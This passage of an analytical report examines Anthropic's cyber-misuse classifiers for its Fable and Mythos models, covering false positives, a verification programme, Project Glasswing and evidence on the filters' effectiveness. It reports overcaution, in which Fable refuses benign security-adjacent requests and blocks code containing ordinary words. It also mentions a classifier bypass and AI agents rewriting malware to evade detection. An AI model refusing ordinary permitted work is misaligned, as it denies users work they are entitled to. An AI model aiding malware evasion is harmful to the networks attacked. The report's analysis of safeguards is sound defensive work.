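Defenders noticed the restrictions immediately. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Programmers with no interest in hacking had trouble too. According to *False Positives*, a project's files could trigger a block or a switch to an older model just by containing words such as "unsafe" and "hook", which are ordinary terms in some kinds of programming.

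These are individual complaints, and the only overall figure comes from Anthropic. Early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the older model, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). The rest include blocks for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and some of those blocks were presumably correct. Still, if a rate near 5% applied equally to everyone, a person with 20 sessions a week would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption that week (1 − 0.95²⁰). The rate almost certainly varies, so security workers would see far more interruptions than people who use Claude to write letters.

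### When false alarms outnumber attackers

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because attackers are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people use a model, 1,000 of them are attackers, and the classifier flags 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else.

The classifier catches 950 attackers but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest users. It classifies 99% of all users correctly, yet 91% of the users it flags are honest. The table compares this with two improvements.

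| Invented filter | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Attackers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of honest users | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flags 0.1% of honest users | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Flags 1%, then a reviewer checks each case | 855 | 500 | 63% |

In the last row, the reviewer clears 95% of the honest users and wrongly clears 10% of the attackers. That removes most of the false alarms, but the reviewer has to check 10,940 cases, and 95 more attackers get away.

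How much evidence Anthropic should require depends on what happens to the person flagged. An honest programmer whose request goes to an older model loses a few minutes, while one whose account is closed may lose access to their work. Anthropic can therefore block requests on weaker evidence than it needs for a ban.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic often can't tell from a request alone whether the user is a security tester or an attacker, so it also considers who the user is. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes the filters for security professionals who prove who they are and what they do. The program began with one level of access, which Anthropic divided into three in October 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

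| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

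Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Firms that apply for Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

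The filters still apply to approved users. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain prohibited in every tier. In an email to one member, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of the member's status, and offered a form for reporting mistaken blocks. The company also warns approved users that the filters may still block permitted work.

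Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and the programme approved them about three hours later. The newsletter thought the block was justified. The approval came before the October changes, and one researcher with a public record of security work is a poor guide to how a new firm or an unknown student would fare.

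Some honest defenders will not qualify for the programme. According to the October version of its page, Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

A verified identity also doesn't guarantee good intentions. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two companies the attacker had also extorted. Bug bounty hunters are among the people Defense Access is meant for. This is a good reason for the programme to require data retention by default, since checking people before giving them access can't show what they do later.

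Approved accounts are also more valuable to steal, because their owners face fewer blocks. The programme requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. With a seven-day limit, the attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks could have used it for at most a week, unless they also stole its replacement.

### Project Glasswing and unequal access

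Anthropic first released its strongest models to a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that secure widely used software, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find the same ones. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the group as small but doesn't give a number. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company held Mythos back for four months.

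One objection is that this helps organisations that already have large security teams, while hospitals, furniture wholesalers and competitors of the chosen companies have to wait. Governments can widen the gap. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the export controls eased in June, Mythos 5 went first to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

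Glasswing can help the wholesaler too, because a flaw fixed by Microsoft is fixed for every customer who installs the update. But attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so customers who are slow to update may be worse off for a while. Early access for the software maker therefore helps small organisations only if updates reach them quickly.

Anthropic has since reduced the inequality. In August it made Mythos 5 available through a scanning tool that returns flaws and suggested fixes but does not let users prompt the model freely. It also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Since October, individual researchers have been able to apply for access to Mythos models through Defense Access. The remaining restrictions mostly apply to offensive work, and the highest tier requires a review conducted with the US government.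 Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for current models.

### Evidence that the filters work

The most precise published result is for the new Fable 5 classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would block an unfamiliar one.

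Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. As of the end of June, nobody had reported a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Both facts are encouraging, but neither shows how often harmful requests get through.

Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the company credits the safeguards. But Fable 5 was generally available for only about two months of the period the report covers, and Mythos was available only to vetted partners. Attackers could also use older Claude models, which had weaker safeguards and were evidently good enough for serious attacks. An investigation that relies partly on classifiers is also likely to overlook the misuse those classifiers miss.

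In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the training delay was not a response to any particular incident.

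This does not contradict the earlier praise, because classifiers must meet a higher standard as models become more capable. A filter that lets through one harmful request in a hundred may be acceptable if the answer is available elsewhere, but may be unacceptable if the model can do something no other tool can. Press accounts of Amodei's essay don't quantify the standard, so it is unclear how far short the classifiers fell.

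### Attackers who go elsewhere

Anthropic can enforce its controls only on its own service. Someone it bans can open another account, use a stolen key, or switch to a different model. The study did not follow people after their bans, so it can't show how many gave up.

After Amazon's report, Anthropic gave the same task to other models. Several less capable ones, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. All the models tested could produce the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic cited this as evidence that the bypass had exposed nothing special. It also means that blocking the behaviour in Fable 5 took little away from attackers.

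Better software around a weaker model can close much of the remaining gap. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a company in Prague that used a much smaller and cheaper model, with more sophisticated scaffolding, to reproduce the security abilities of Mythos that outsiders could verify. Such software doesn't need a huge data centre, and many of the attackers in autumn 2026 were already using models that anyone can download.

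Filters on Claude are still worth having because switching to another model takes time, open-weight models need hardware or a host, and a beginner who gets refused may not bother to look elsewhere. The filters matter most where Claude can do something other available models can't. Anthropic has proposed rating each newly discovered bypass partly on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. ARiES has no comparable input. Adding one would help show which of the 832 accounts got help they could not easily have found elsewhere.

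### What network defenders can do

Guru and colleagues urge organisations to fix software flaws faster. Verizon's breach data support this advice better than the study does, and the advice holds whether or not AI caused the rise in exploitation. Organisations also have to know what software they run, and the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* lists an inventory among the recommended defences.

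Software updates would not stop an attacker who logs in with the bookkeeper's password. Attackers misused login details in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's report, and 83% of the incidents in which they gained more permissions on a system did not involve exploiting a software flaw. For these attacks, stronger login checks and fewer unnecessary permissions matter more than updates.

There is also a strong case for watching activity inside the network. The Russian-speaking espionage group's use of AI agents is better evidence for this than the ten-point gap in ARiES scores. The agents rewrote malware until security products stopped recognising it, so a defender who only looks for known malicious files would miss it. But the rewritten program still has to do something on the network. If the bookkeeper's computer suddenly copies the entire customer database at three in the morning, the wholesaler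 can detect that without recognising the program or knowing whether a person or an agent is behind it.

An alert that nobody reads until the next working day would be too late to stop an attack like the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems. A small firm may therefore need to let its systems cut off suspicious accounts automatically, although false alarms will sometimes lock out an employee who is working late.

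Guru and colleagues also encourage defenders to use AI, and expect it to help defence more than attack in the long run. The study cannot test that expectation, because all its accounts belonged to people Anthropic had identified as attackers.

The study supports relying less on the number of techniques when ranking attackers. That number correlated only weakly with risk scores, and GTG-1002's total was unremarkable, although neither finding measures damage. The advice matters mainly to threat analysts, since most companies never rank attackers. An analyst facing two intruders could start with the one who has reached more sensitive systems or is moving faster, even if the other has used twice as many techniques.
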